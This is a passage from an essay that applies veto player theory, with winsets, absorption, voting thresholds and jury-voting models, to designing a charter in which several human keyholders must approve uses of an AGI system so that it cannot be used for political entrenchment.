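| 5 | Between 0 and 10 |
| −1 | Between −2 and 0 |

The first three all accept any level between 0 and 4, so their winset is (0, 4). The keyholder at 2 sets the upper limit because the other two would accept higher levels. She would accept even 3.9, almost twice what she wants, because her only alternative is to stay at 0.

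The keyholder at −1 accepts only levels below 0, while the other three accept only levels above 0. If she joins them, the winset is empty, so the status quo stays.

The same result follows from the unanimity core, the set of points that no unanimous vote can change. The winset is empty exactly when the status quo lies in the core. For keyholders at 2, 3 and 5, the core runs from 2 to 5, as it ran from 2 to 8 for the five keyholders who could not agree to correct their staff. Adding the keyholder at −1 extends the core down to −1, so it includes the status quo at 0. On a single issue like this, a charter prevents any increase in the use of private data only if at least one keyholder's ideal point is at 0 or below.

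### Ordinary policy and entrenchment

Most decisions involve more than one issue. Tsebelis introduces the two-dimensional version with legislators setting the defence and social security budgets at the same time. Each legislator's favourite combination is a point on a graph with one budget on each axis. A circle centred on that point and passing through the status quo contains every combination the legislator prefers to the status quo. If all the legislators have to agree, the winset is the area where their circles overlap.

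For an AGI project, the horizontal axis can represent ordinary policy, from left to right, and the vertical axis can represent entrenchment, meaning abuse that makes the keyholders harder to remove from power. The present rules are at 0. A level of 1 might mean using the AGI to design electoral rules that favour all incumbents, and a level of 4 might mean cancelling elections. Negative levels make the keyholders easier to remove, for example through shorter terms.

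The status quo is at (0, 0), and the three keyholders are A at (−3, 2), B at (3, 2) and C at (0, 2.5). They disagree widely about ordinary policy, and A and B would never accept each other's programmes.

Now someone proposes leaving ordinary policy unchanged and raising entrenchment to some level *y*. The square of A's distance from the status quo is 3² + 2² = 13, and the square of A's distance from the proposal is 9 + (*y* − 2)². A accepts if the second number is smaller, which is true when *y* is between 0 and 4. B's position mirrors A's, so B accepts the same levels. C accepts anything between 0 and 5. All three therefore accept any point (0, *y*) with 0 < *y* < 4.

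Tsebelis uses the size of the winset to measure how easily policy can change, and by this measure the group looks well protected. A alone would accept anything inside a circle with an area of about 41. The overlap between A's circle and B's has an area of about 3.3, 92% smaller. The disagreement between A and B rules out any large change in ordinary policy, but every point in the overlap lies above the horizontal axis, so every change that can still pass includes some entrenchment.

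Suppose a fourth keyholder, D, is at (0, −1) and would like the keyholders to be slightly easier to remove than they are now.

| Keyholder | Ideal point | Distance from (0, 0) | Distance from (0, 2) | Accepts a move to (0, 2)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−3, 2) | 3.6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| B | (3, 2) | 3.6 | 3.0 | Yes |
| C | (0, 2.5) | 2.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
| D | (0, −1) | 1.0 | 3.0 | No |

D's circle lies entirely below the horizontal axis, so it does not overlap the area that A, B and C accept, and nothing can now win the consent of all four. D agrees completely with C about ordinary policy, so a founder choosing keyholders to represent a range of political opinion might have left D out as redundant.

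Distance between the keyholders' preferences protects outsiders from an abuse only if the keyholders are far apart on that particular issue. Madison relied on the dissimilarity of two legislative chambers, but their members can differ on almost everything and still share an interest in staying in office.

### When a keyholder who dislikes abuse accepts it

A keyholder who dislikes entrenchment will not necessarily block it. If E, at (3, −1), replaces D, all four keyholders now prefer (0.2, 0.4) to the status quo. E dislikes entrenchment as much as D does but also wants ordinary policy to move well to the right, so E accepts some entrenchment in exchange for a small shift in policy. A accepts the shift in exchange for the entrenchment.

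E's average distance from A, B and C is 4.8, compared with 4.0 for D. Anyone who ranked candidates by average distance from the others would therefore choose E and get the weaker safeguard. This is consistent with Tsebelis's result about distance, which is narrower than it is usually summarized to be. He proves that the winset cannot grow when one of two players moves directly away from the other along the same line. A player who moves away in a different direction can make agreement easier.

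The example gives a step of entrenchment and a step of ordinary policy equal weight. If E weighted the squared vertical distance at least twice as heavily as the squared horizontal distance, no proposal would be acceptable to all four. A good guardian against entrenchment is therefore someone who cares about preventing it much more than about anything else the others could put in the same proposal. Offers outside the proposal, such as money or a job, could still win that person's consent.

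The protection D offers also depends on when D is appointed. Suppose A, B and C have already moved to (0, 2.3) before D is appointed. A and B would accept a reduction to 2, but C prefers 2.5 and refuses. C would like an increase, which A and B refuse. With circular indifference curves, the unanimity core is the triangle formed by A, B and C, including its edges, and (0, 2.3) is inside it. Appointing D then would not change the position, because D can refuse further entrenchment but cannot make C accept less. D would need a stop key to do more.

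Tsebelis uses a similar triangle, with the House, the Senate and the president at its corners, to explain why President Clinton's ambitious health care plan failed. The existing health system lay inside the triangle. Small changes were possible later because each chamber is a group whose members can form different majorities.

### Absorption

The map also shows why a keyholder whose preferences lie among those of the others adds no protection. Suppose F joins A, B and C with an ideal point at (0, 2.2), inside their triangle.

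If A, B and C all prefer a proposal to the status quo, F does too, so F never refuses anything that the other three accept. The points equally far from the proposal and the status quo form a straight line. Everyone on one side of this line prefers the proposal, and everyone on the other side prefers the status quo. A, B and C are all on the proposal's side, so the whole triangle between them, which contains F, is on that side too.

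Tsebelis proves this absorption rule for any number of dimensions. On a line, the rule means only the two most extreme veto players matter. In the first example, the keyholders at 2 and 5 absorb the one at 3.

Starting from (0, 0), C never refuses anything that A and B both accept, so C adds no protection against the first abuse. But C is not absorbed in general, because it lies slightly above the line between A and B. Once entrenchment has gone past 2, C's veto stops A and B from reducing it.

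In France, for example, the president has to sign government ordinances, which gives him a veto. The veto makes no difference when he belongs to the same majority as the government. When President Mitterrand faced a government of the right, he used the same legal power to block its ordinances by refusing to sign them. This stopped the measures only until the government passed them through parliament as ordinary laws, which he could not veto.

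A leader who wants to look constrained can exploit absorption by appointing twelve respected moderates whose views lie among those of the three existing keyholders. The charter would then list fifteen keyholders with vetoes, but together they would block only what the original three would have blocked.

These moderates could still help in some cases. Absorption assumes that everyone understands what a proposal does, whereas the formula for keyholders who may share a mistaken view allows an extra keyholder to notice something the rest have missed. F could expose a disguised abuse that A, B and C would reject if they understood it, but would not help against an abuse that they understand and want.

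### Evidence from labour laws

The geometry follows from its assumptions, but only evidence can show whether distance between real politicians blocks change. Tsebelis's *Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (1999) found that divided governments pass fewer significant labour laws, based on laws and decrees in fifteen West European countries between 1981 and 1991. Tsebelis measured each government's ideological range, which is the distance on a left–right scale between its two most extreme parties. Parties in between don't count, because of absorption. He took the parties' positions mainly from experts' judgements.

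Governments also passed more significant laws the longer they lasted and the more they differed from their predecessors.

The effect of ideological range was modest. According to Ganghof's *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis* (2003), a critical review of the field, the most divided government passed about one fewer labour law than a single-party government. One law is not negligible, since the sample contained only 75 significant laws, or five per country. But the result depends heavily on four governments, in Belgium, Sweden, Greece and the United Kingdom, three of which were in office for a very long time and so had more time to pass laws. Without those four, the relationship is no longer statistically significant.

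Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) later ran a much larger test in *Veto player theory and reform making in Western Europe*. They collected about 5,600 reform measures on welfare, labour, taxes and the economy from 13 countries over 20 years. They took the measures from more than a thousand reports by country experts for businesses and governments, and checked them against OECD surveys. Party positions came from election manifestos, so they could change over time.

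Across all governments, ideological range had no detectable effect on the number of reforms, but it did have an effect in minimal winning cabinets, coalitions that would lose their majority if any party left. In these cabinets, the predicted number of reforms fell from about 21 a year for the most united governments to about 14 for the most divided.

This pattern makes sense if only real vetoes matter. An oversized coalition can pass a law without at least one of its parties, and a minority government needs votes from parties outside it, so in both cases the governing parties don't match the actual veto players. They do match in minimal winning cabinets, where distance between the parties' preferences does seem to block change. Tsebelis's own data also showed a significant effect only for minimal winning cabinets.

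Other tests have given mixed results. *Constraining Ministerial Power* (Becher 2009) studied labour market reforms in industrial democracies from 1973 to 2000, and its results support the view that veto players limit how far ministers can pursue their parties' goals. But Angelova and her colleagues also cite a study of 52 international labour conventions that found no support for the theory.

In the same data, governments introduced about a quarter more reforms in recession years. A crisis can make people with different preferences agree that the status quo is intolerable, which would help a leader who waits for a war scare before asking the keyholders for approval.

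This evidence moderately supports the claim that the distance between keyholders' preferences matters when all of them must consent. We can infer little from it about how large the effect would be, because a government that fails to agree on working hours this year can try again next year, and none of the studies examined a decision about whether to seize power.

### Ganghof's criticisms

Ganghof agrees that people with vetoes use them to get what they want, which he calls plain common sense. But he complains that researchers have too much freedom in deciding who has a veto and what each holder wants.

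He gives the example of a study of pension reform, which found that the British government had made significant concessions even though it was supposed to face no veto players. The study's author then divided the executive into several players so that vetoes could explain the concessions. With this much flexibility, a researcher can produce a veto player explanation for almost any outcome.

Tsebelis fixes the counting rules in advance and applies them everywhere. He counts every party in a governing coalition, even one whose votes the coalition does not need, because ignoring a partner has political consequences. He doesn't count opposition parties under a minority government, because such governments usually sit in the political centre and have strong procedural powers to get their way. The larger study gives some reason to doubt both rules. Even so, the founders designing a charter should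 also fix their rules in advance, by writing down who can refuse, and why, before the first request arrives. Otherwise someone can always argue afterwards that the real veto lay somewhere else.

Ganghof also thinks Tsebelis is too quick to treat some veto players as absorbed. Tsebelis argues that judges will usually be absorbed if political parties choose them, since the parties pick people whose views fall within the range of their own. German tax policy is a counterexample. Judges and parties there agree that different kinds of income should be taxed equally. But parties weigh this principle against budgets, elections and economic efficiency, whereas judges need a position they can defend legally. The Constitutional Court has therefore demanded more equality than the parties want, and has become an important veto player.

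An AGI keyholder who shares the leader's general aims may still provide some protection, because she may refuse a particular act if her job requires her to judge it by different standards. An election commissioner or an auditor might refuse an act that a cabinet colleague with the same politics would approve.

Ganghof's criticism about measurement is more serious. The policies people support depend on what they believe those policies will do, as well as on what they want in general. After the United States cut its top tax rates in 1986, the Labour governments of Australia and New Zealand also made large cuts, although neither favoured cutting taxes for the rich in principle. Tsebelis wrote that once they had decided to cut taxes, their partisanship was immaterial. Ganghof's explanation is that finance ministers had changed their minds about what high tax rates would achieve, which a score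 for left-wing or right-wing ideology could not have predicted.

A keyholder's position on an abuse can move in the same way, even if her values don't change. Someone who sincerely opposes postponing elections may approve a postponement if a briefing convinces her that a foreign power has compromised the voting machines.

Researchers also can't observe preferences directly, and often infer them from the behaviour they want to explain. If we infer from a keyholder's veto of a surveillance request that she opposes surveillance, we can't then use her opposition to explain the veto. Tsebelis largely avoids this circularity because his experts scored the parties on a general left–right scale, not on the labour laws themselves. But that scale may not capture the parties' positions on labour laws. Ganghof doubts that the study could have refuted the theory, since people would have blamed the scale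 for a negative result.

I think we can accept most of this and still use the map, because choosing five keyholders does not require a theory that predicts legislation in fifteen countries.

The founders need to know where a few people stand on a few specific acts, and they can investigate each person in far more depth than an expert survey investigates a party.

Ganghof suggests using a sacrifice ratio, which improves the map for this purpose. The ratio is the distance from a veto player's ideal point to the furthest outcome she will accept, divided by the distance from her ideal point to the status quo. Tsebelis in effect assumes a ratio of 1, because his veto players accept anything even slightly better than the status quo and reject anything worse. An opposition party that would lose votes by helping the government might have a ratio of 0.6, so it refuses many proposals that it mildly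 prefers. A small party that badly wants to stay in a coalition may have a ratio above 1 and accept small losses.

D, who wants entrenchment at −1, is one step from the status quo. With a ratio of 1.5, D would accept anything within 1.5 steps, including (0, 0.4), which A, B and C also accept. A keyholder anxious to keep her seat may therefore approve an abuse she dislikes.

### Placing real candidates

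To compare candidate keyholders' positions on entrenchment, the founders can list specific acts from mild to severe and ask which candidates would refuse each one and what evidence supports the answer. The list might start with using the system to write campaign messages for the party in power, then go on to reading opponents' private messages, barring a rival from running and postponing an election. This is more practical than using a left–right score, which can't show a candidate's position on entrenchment.

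Past decisions are usually the best evidence of a candidate's preferences, particularly refusals that went against the candidate's own interests. A judge's ruling against the government that appointed her is stronger evidence than a ruling against that government's opponents. Votes are harder to interpret than they look, because a legislator may vote against a surveillance bill because it goes too far, because it doesn't go far enough, or mainly because of party discipline. Comparing several votes on bills of different severity can help separate these explanations.

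Keyholders' public statements are plentiful, but they are weak evidence of preferences because they are easy to make. They are stronger evidence when they are specific, when they go against the speaker's interests, and when going back on them would be embarrassing.

Interests may be more reliable than either, provided that one asks exactly who gains from the abuse. In the example, A, B and C all like entrenchment because it would keep all three in power. If A instead proposed to make only A irremovable, B and C would have every reason to refuse. Rivals therefore guard well against each other's coups but not against a joint coup, such as the partnership between a head of government and an AI company that nonplus warned about.

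The founders should look for people who would lose if the keyholders jointly abused their power. An opposition leader who expects to win the next election would lose a great deal if the keyholders cancelled it. But giving her a key also makes her one of the people whom entrenchment would keep in power. A short, non-renewable term would make the key worth less to her, although the keyholders could abolish the limit as part of the abuse.

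The estimate of each candidate's position should be a range, not a single point. Suppose the best estimate of a candidate's position on entrenchment is −0.5, with a standard error of 1. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 31% chance that the candidate's true position is above 0, meaning they would welcome some entrenchment. With two such candidates and independent errors, the chance that both are above 0 is about 10%. But the errors probably won't be independent if the founders relied on the same sources for both candidates, or if one emergency could change both their minds.

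Given this much uncertainty, it is safer to appoint two or three people who seem strongly opposed to entrenchment, for different reasons, than to look for one person with exactly the right position. These appointees should also care little about the ordinary policies that the other keyholders could offer them.

### The dispute of November 2026

A public argument among AI company leaders shows how little statements can reveal about their preferences. On 25 November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported a clash over whether people should willingly step aside for AI. It said some people at Anthropic believed sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over some decisions. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman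 of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). According to Constantin's *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026), he also accused his rivals of relying on slogans, and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

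By the end of their argument, all three chief figures had said that people should stay in charge. From these statements alone, a founder would place them at nearly the same point, and could not tell whether the agreement was sincere or whether no executive could safely say anything else. Anthropic had listed its shares only six days earlier, as BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) shows, and all three companies compete for customers and public trust.

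The larger problem is that this axis measured whether keyholders think AI should govern people, when the relevant question is whether they think a few people should use AI to govern everyone else. Someone could sincerely oppose any handover to machines and still want personal control of those machines, since humans are in charge in a dictatorship with obedient AI as well as in a democracy.

Amodei's remark about democratic processes comes closest to addressing the entrenchment axis. It is slightly better than no evidence, because critics could quote it if he ever supported an abuse. But it doesn't specify which uses he would refuse, and The Straits Times noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks on the subject.

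His warning that AI may need limits on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build ever more capable AI, is stronger evidence. Anthropic said its own model had written over 90% of its code by September and was speeding up work on the next model, so such limits could set the company back considerably. But the warning is evidence of his views on the pace of AI development, and reveals little about who he thinks should control the result.

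The report about Anthropic's employees leaves it unclear who the keyholder would be. If the company held the key, its position might depend on its board, its chief executive or the staff who carry out decisions, and they may disagree. A founder would learn more by asking each of them, before granting the key, to commit in writing to refusing specific acts, such as helping a government postpone an election, and then checking whether the company had ever turned down a profitable request of that kind.

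## Setting the threshold and checking cohesion inside groups

A company, legislature, court or international council that holds a key to AGI has to turn the views of its directors or members into a single yes or no. Tsebelis calls such a body a collective veto player. A set of keyholders with a threshold is also a collective veto player, for example when any four of five can approve a use.

A body like this can contain more vetoes than its rules suggest. Tsebelis compares two parliaments of five equal parties, both deciding by majority. In the first, any three parties can combine to pass a law. In the second, the same three parties always govern together, so each of them can block what the other two want. The second parliament therefore has three veto players and can make fewer changes. Similarly, if five of the nine directors on an AGI board agreed never to act without each other, each of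 the five would have a veto. But if one leader controlled all five, the board would add no protection beyond the leader's own key.

### How many refusals it takes to block

If *k* of *n* keyholders must approve, blocking takes *n* − *k* + 1 refusals, because that leaves only *k* − 1 people to approve. Blocking takes two refusals under a four-of-five rule, four under a six-of-nine rule and one under unanimity.

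This changes the value of a keyholder like D, who wanted less entrenchment than the status quo and could stop A, B and C from increasing it. D could do so only because all four had to agree. Under a three-of-four rule, A, B and C outvote D, and the public is no safer than if the founders had never appointed D. On a single issue, a proposal to raise entrenchment fails only if at least *n* − *k* + 1 keyholders have ideal points at or below the present level. If the founders lower the threshold by one, they need one more such keyholder to block the proposal.

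Finding keyholders who would resist entrenchment is hard because nobody can be sure where a candidate stands. Suppose five of nine keyholders would welcome entrenchment, and the founders chose the other four expecting them to resist it. Suppose also that each of those four has a 31% chance of welcoming it after all, as estimated earlier, and that the founders' errors about them are independent.

| Approvals needed, out of nine | Genuine opponents needed to block | Chance that the four include enough |
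|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 23% |
| 7 | 3 | 63% |
| 8 | 2 | 91% |
| 9 | 1 | 99% |

Under the six-of-nine rule, the founders have to be right about all four people. Under unanimity, they have to be right about one.

Some countries set a higher threshold for entrenchment than for other decisions. According to *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments*, Israel's parliament, the Knesset, can pass a Basic Law, which serves as a constitution, by simple majority, but it needs 80 of its 120 members to extend its own term. If everyone votes, 41 members can stop the Knesset from extending its term, whereas stopping most other laws takes 60. An AGI charter could copy this by requiring more approvals for any use of the AGI that affects elections, courts or the keyholders' own terms. The higher threshold would also have to apply to changing the threshold itself, because otherwise a smaller majority could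 lower it and then approve the abuse.

### Cohesion under majority rule

Tsebelis's prediction that cohesive groups make change harder applies to groups that decide by simple majority. He derives it using a geometric object called the yolk.

Picture the members of a committee as points on a map with two issues. A median line is any line that has a majority of the members on it or to one side, and also a majority on it or to the other side. The yolk is the smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line. Its centre is roughly the political centre of the committee, and its radius, *r*, measures how far the committee is from having a single agreed centre. If the status quo is at distance *d* from the centre of the yolk, every proposal that can beat it by majority vote lies within a circle around that centre with radius

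*d* + 2*r*

To see why, take a proposal that wins and draw the line halfway between it and the status quo, at right angles to the line that joins them. Everyone on the proposal's side of this halfway line prefers the proposal, so a majority must be on that side. The median line parallel to the halfway line must then be at least as far towards the proposal as the halfway line, and it passes within *r* of the centre. If the halfway line went through the centre, the proposal would be *d* from the centre, the same distance as the status quo. Moving the halfway line outwards by *r* moves the proposal outwards by 2*r*.

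With *d* = 3 and *r* = 0, the circle has a radius of 3. If *r* rises to 0.5, the radius rises to 4 and the area grows by 78%. A divided committee may therefore permit changes that a united one would reject, but the formula gives only an outer limit, and the winset can be much smaller than the circle.

In the example with keyholders A, B and C, A was at (−3, 2), B at (3, 2) and C at (0, 2.5), with ordinary policy on the horizontal axis and entrenchment on the vertical. When all three had to agree, A and B ruled out any large move to the left or right. If any two can decide, A and C can approve (−2, 2), which moves policy well to the left and raises entrenchment. B can object but can't block it. The following week, B and C can make the mirror-image move to the right.

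*r* depends on how balanced the members' positions are, as well as on how much they disagree. Suppose one member is in the middle of the map and four others are at the corners of a large square around her. The four disagree enormously, but every median line passes through the member in the middle, so *r* is 0. Although the board looks diverse, it votes as she would alone, because a proposal can win a majority whenever she prefers it to the status quo, and only then.

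The yolk also tends to shrink as the number of members with distinct positions grows. Tsebelis uses this to justify replacing a chamber of several hundred legislators with a single imaginary legislator near its centre. Enlarging an AGI board from 9 to 90 members therefore doesn't add vetoes if the board still decides by majority. A larger board may be harder to manipulate, but its decisions will still be close to what its central members want.

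### Cohesion when more than a majority must agree

The effect of cohesion reverses with a higher threshold. Suppose four of five keyholders must approve any change on a single issue, and their ideal points are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the status quo is at 2, an increase fails because only the keyholders at 3, 4 and 5 want it, and a decrease fails because only the keyholder at 1 wants it. Changes in either direction also fail from every other status quo up to 4.

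Now suppose the five are closer together, at 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2. They protect only a status quo between 2.9 and 3.1, a range one tenth as long. If the status quo is outside that range, at least four of them want to move it in the same direction.

The table also shows what each group would accept if the status quo were 0.

| Approvals needed | Divided group: protected range | Divided group: accepts from 0 | Cohesive group: protected range | Cohesive group: accepts from 0 |
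|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 3 only | Up to 6 | 3 only | Up to 6 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 to 4 | Up to 4 | 2.9 to 3.1 | Up to 5.8 |
| 5 of 5 | 1 to 5 | Up to 2 | 2.8 to 3.2 | Up to 5.6 |

In each case the limit depends on the pivotal member, whose vote completes the required number. Under the four-of-five rule, this is the second most reluctant member, who is at 2 in the divided group and 2.9 in the cohesive one. For thresholds above simple majority, Tsebelis measures cohesion by the distance between the pivotal member and the group's centre, and finds that the winset grows as this distance shrinks. Under simple majority, the pivotal member is the one in the middle, so cohesion makes no difference on a single issue.

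*An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity* uses a similar example to explain why some constitutions are harder to amend than others. Seven legislators have ideal points from 1 to 7. If five must agree to an amendment, no existing provision from 3 to 5 can be changed, and if six must agree, the protected range widens to include everything from 2 to 6.

The designer of an AGI charter therefore has to choose the threshold and the membership together. Raising the threshold from three of five to five of five cuts the limit of what the divided group will accept by two thirds, from 6 to 2, but lowers the cohesive group's limit only from 6 to 5.6. A leader who has filled a board with people who think alike loses almost nothing by agreeing to a unanimity rule, and can point to the rule as proof of good faith.

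The divided group still accepts some increase from 0 under every rule, since all five members want one. A cohesive group whose members all oppose entrenchment will refuse it under any threshold, so a designer should worry about cohesion mainly when she doesn't know the group's position.

### What a higher threshold costs

So far the keyholders have known exactly what they were voting on. In practice they will sometimes approve an abuse by mistake or refuse a use that would have done good. Suppose each of nine keyholders independently approves a given abuse with probability 0.2 and a given legitimate use with probability 0.9. The chance that at least *k* approve is the sum of the probabilities of exactly *k* approvals, *k* + 1, and so on up to nine.

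The fourth column adds a one-in-ten chance that all nine share a view and approve the abuse together. It uses the earlier formula, with the threshold rule instead of unanimity.

| Approvals needed | Refusals that block | Abuse passes, independent judgement | Abuse passes, one-in-ten shared view | Legitimate use passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 2.0% | 11.8% | 99.9% |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 0.3% | 10.3% | 99.2% |
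| 7 of 9 | 3 | 0.03% | 10.03% | 94.7% |
| 8 of 9 | 2 | 0.002% | 10.002% | 77.5% |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 0.00005% | 10.00005% | 38.7% |

If the keyholders judge independently, requiring six of nine to approve stops almost every abuse and allows almost every legitimate use. Requiring all nine to approve makes an abuse about 6,000 times less likely than under the six-of-nine rule, but it also blocks three in five legitimate uses.

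Shared views remove nearly all of that benefit. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the keyholders all make the same mistake, requiring nine approvals instead of six lowers the risk only from 10.3% to 10.0%. The higher threshold still refuses as many good uses as it would if the keyholders judged independently, unless they also tend to approve good uses together. A project that has raised its threshold to seven would probably gain more from giving one keyholder her own investigators than from raising the threshold again.

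Whether to require the last few approvals depends on how bad an abuse would be. Suppose the keyholders receive 100 legitimate requests for every attempted abuse. Requiring nine approvals instead of seven blocks about 56 more of the legitimate requests and, if the keyholders judge independently, lowers the chance that the abuse passes by 0.03 percentage points. This is worthwhile only if one abuse does at least as much harm as blocking nearly 180,000 legitimate requests. A permanent seizure of power might be that bad, but reading a few politicians' messages probably isn't. So unanimity among many keyholders makes sense for a short list of acts that would be very hard to reverse, and a threshold such as seven of nine makes sense for the rest. The calculation somewhat overstates the harm from blocking legitimate requests, since staff can revise and resubmit them, but a leader can also resubmit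 an abusive request.

Founders could instead divide the nine people into three bodies of three, perhaps a company board, a government committee and a panel of judges. Each body decides by majority, and all three must agree, so an abuse needs at least six approvals. Abuses pass 0.11% of the time and legitimate uses 91.8% of the time. If members make mistakes independently, a simple seven-of-nine rule does better on both counts. But two determined opponents can block an abuse if they sit in the same body, whereas blocking it under the seven-of-nine rule takes three. The arrangement therefore suits founders who can find one trustworthy institution better than those who can find only scattered trustworthy individuals.

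### Counting coalitions in the European Union

Another way to judge a threshold is to count the combinations of members that could approve something. *The European Convention and the Rome and Brussels IGCs* (Tsebelis, 2005) does this for the Council of the European Union, where governments had different numbers of votes. With 15 members, about 8% of all possible coalitions had enough votes to pass a law. After the Union grew to 25 members, only 3.6% did under the Treaty of Nice. A convention on a new constitution proposed rules that would have raised the share to 22.5%, but Spain and Poland objected, and governments settled on about 10%.

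Under the Nice rules, a law needed a large majority of the weighted votes, a majority of the countries, and the support of countries with 62% of the population. Requiring all three was supposed to make the rules especially strict, but the last two conditions added almost nothing, since only 712 of the roughly 1.2 million coalitions with enough weighted votes failed either one. A charter can likewise list several conditions for approving a use of AGI, and a reader should check whether any realistic group of keyholders could meet the strictest one but fail another.

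By the same count, a six-of-nine rule allows 130 winning combinations out of 512, about a quarter, and unanimity allows one. But Tsebelis warns that these counts leave out preferences. Winning coalitions may be a tiny share of the possible ones and still form extremely often, because their member countries want nearly the same things.

### Absent members and automatic votes

The effective threshold may differ from the one written in the charter. The European Parliament could propose certain amendments only with an absolute majority, which is more than half of all its members, present or not. Tsebelis points out that every absence therefore raised the share of present members who had to agree. An amendment needed two thirds of those voting when a quarter of the members were away, three quarters when a third were away, and everyone when half were away. Members often had business in Brussels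 or at home, so the Parliament's leaders moved important votes to Wednesdays and campaigned against absenteeism.

Members who always vote no have a similar effect. If a proposal needs four of six parties and one party opposes everything, it needs four of the remaining five. Governments in the French Fourth Republic sometimes put themselves in this position by announcing that they would not count Communist votes in their favour.

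Tsebelis uses the United States Senate to show how much a hidden threshold can matter. A senator could delay a bill indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators voted to end the debate, and the minority party nearly always had the 41 seats needed to prevent that. Important laws therefore required support from both parties even when one party controlled the presidency and both chambers. Tsebelis uses this to explain a finding by David Mayhew, a historian of Congress, that seems to contradict veto player theory: the country passed about as many important laws when one party held all three as when control was divided.

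In an AGI project, a keyholder who always votes yes is the more dangerous distortion. He adds no protection under unanimity, but under a lower threshold he also weakens the protection the others provide. If three of nine keyholders approve whatever the leader proposes, a six-of-nine rule needs only three approvals from the other six. With the probabilities used above, the chance that an abuse passes rises from 0.3% to 9.9%. With four such keyholders it rises to 26%. Anyone judging how strict a charter's rule is should therefore subtract the automatic approvals from both the threshold and the number of keyholders.

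Absences can also reduce the number of approvals needed if the charter defines the threshold as a share of those present. A rule of "two thirds of the keyholders present" allows two people to approve a coup at a meeting of three, and a leader can choose when the meeting is held. A rule of "six keyholders" counts every absence as a refusal, which is safer when the request is to start something dangerous. But if four of the nine are ill or out of reach, nothing can be approved until one of them returns.

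### Why unanimity can make people approve more readily

The arithmetic above assumes that a keyholder is equally likely to approve an abuse at any threshold. In 1998 the game theorists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer questioned this assumption for juries, arguing that requiring a unanimous verdict can make a jury more likely to convict an innocent person.

Their reasoning starts from the only situation in which a juror's vote matters. If conviction must be unanimous, one juror's vote to acquit changes the verdict only when every other juror votes to convict. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent should therefore assume that all the others vote to convict. They have seen evidence too, and together they are probably right, so she votes to convict as well. But every juror can reason this way, and then a vote to convict no longer shows that the juror found the evidence convincing.

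The same argument applies to keyholders, with approving a use in place of convicting a defendant. Suppose six keyholders each run their own check on a request. Half of all requests are abuses, and each check is right 70% of the time. One keyholder's check suggests an abuse. If the other five approved because their checks came out clean, each of their results multiplies the odds that the request is legitimate by 7/3. Her own result cancels one of the five, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. If she considers approving an abuse and refusing a legitimate request equally bad, she should sign.

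If all six think this way, none of them can take the others' approvals at face value. In the model's equilibrium, a keyholder with a suspicious result signs just often enough that a colleague in the same position is indifferent between signing and refusing. For six keyholders, that means signing 65% of the time.

| Rule and behaviour of six keyholders | Abuse passes | Legitimate use passes |
|---|---|---|
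| All must approve, and each follows her own check | 0.07% | 12% |
| All must approve, and each allows for the others' approval | 19% | 52% |
| Four must approve, and each follows her own check | 7% | 74% |

Under the four-of-six rule, a keyholder's vote matters only when exactly three others approve. The others' results then roughly cancel out, so she has no reason to ignore her own. In this model, the lower threshold is better on both counts. Adding keyholders doesn't make unanimity safer either, because the chance of approving an abuse rises towards 23% as the group grows, while under majority rule it falls towards zero.

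According to *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting*, Dekel and Piccione showed in 2000 that the same predictions hold when people vote one after another, even though later voters can see the earlier votes. The first voter's refusal still changes the outcome only if everyone after her would have approved.

### What happened in the laboratory

Few people explicitly reason about their vote this way, so they may not behave as the model predicts. Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey tested whether they do in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000). They used two jars, one with seven red balls and three blue, the other with seven blue and three red. One jar was chosen at random, each member of a group privately drew one ball from it, and the group then voted on which jar it was. A vote for red stood for a vote to convict. The experiment varied the group size (three or six), whether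 red needed a majority or a unanimous vote, and whether the group took a straw poll before the real vote.

Under unanimity, between 30% and 50% of the people who had drawn a blue ball voted red, against their own evidence. The model predicts 31% for groups of three and 65% for groups of six, so people in groups of six probably did this less often than predicted.

For group decisions in groups of six, the model predicts that unanimity will produce more false convictions than majority rule, 19% against 7%, but in the experiment it produced fewer. The probability of a unanimous conviction is the product of six individual probabilities, so a small drop in each lowers it a lot. If people with a blue ball voted red half the time instead of 65% of the time, false convictions would fall from 19% to about 8%. People also make mistakes, and under unanimity a single mistaken vote for blue is enough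 to acquit. A version of the theory in which people sometimes choose the worse option can account for both the individual votes and the group decisions.

This is good evidence that a unanimity rule changes how people vote, but weak evidence that it makes the group's decisions more dangerous. The participants also had little money at stake and no leader watching them.

*In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) disputes the theory itself by adding two features of real trials that the model lacks. A split jury often leads to a mistrial, after which a new jury may hear the case, and jurors talk to each other before they vote. With either feature, under some conditions, each juror does best to vote according to her own evidence. When jurors do so, unanimity produces fewer errors than any other rule.

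Unanimity may not encourage as much discussion as this defence needs. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen said that the unanimity rule did not seem to encourage discussion as well as some people had thought. At the time, he was studying how voting rules affect people's incentives to talk and how jurors with ethical motives might behave.

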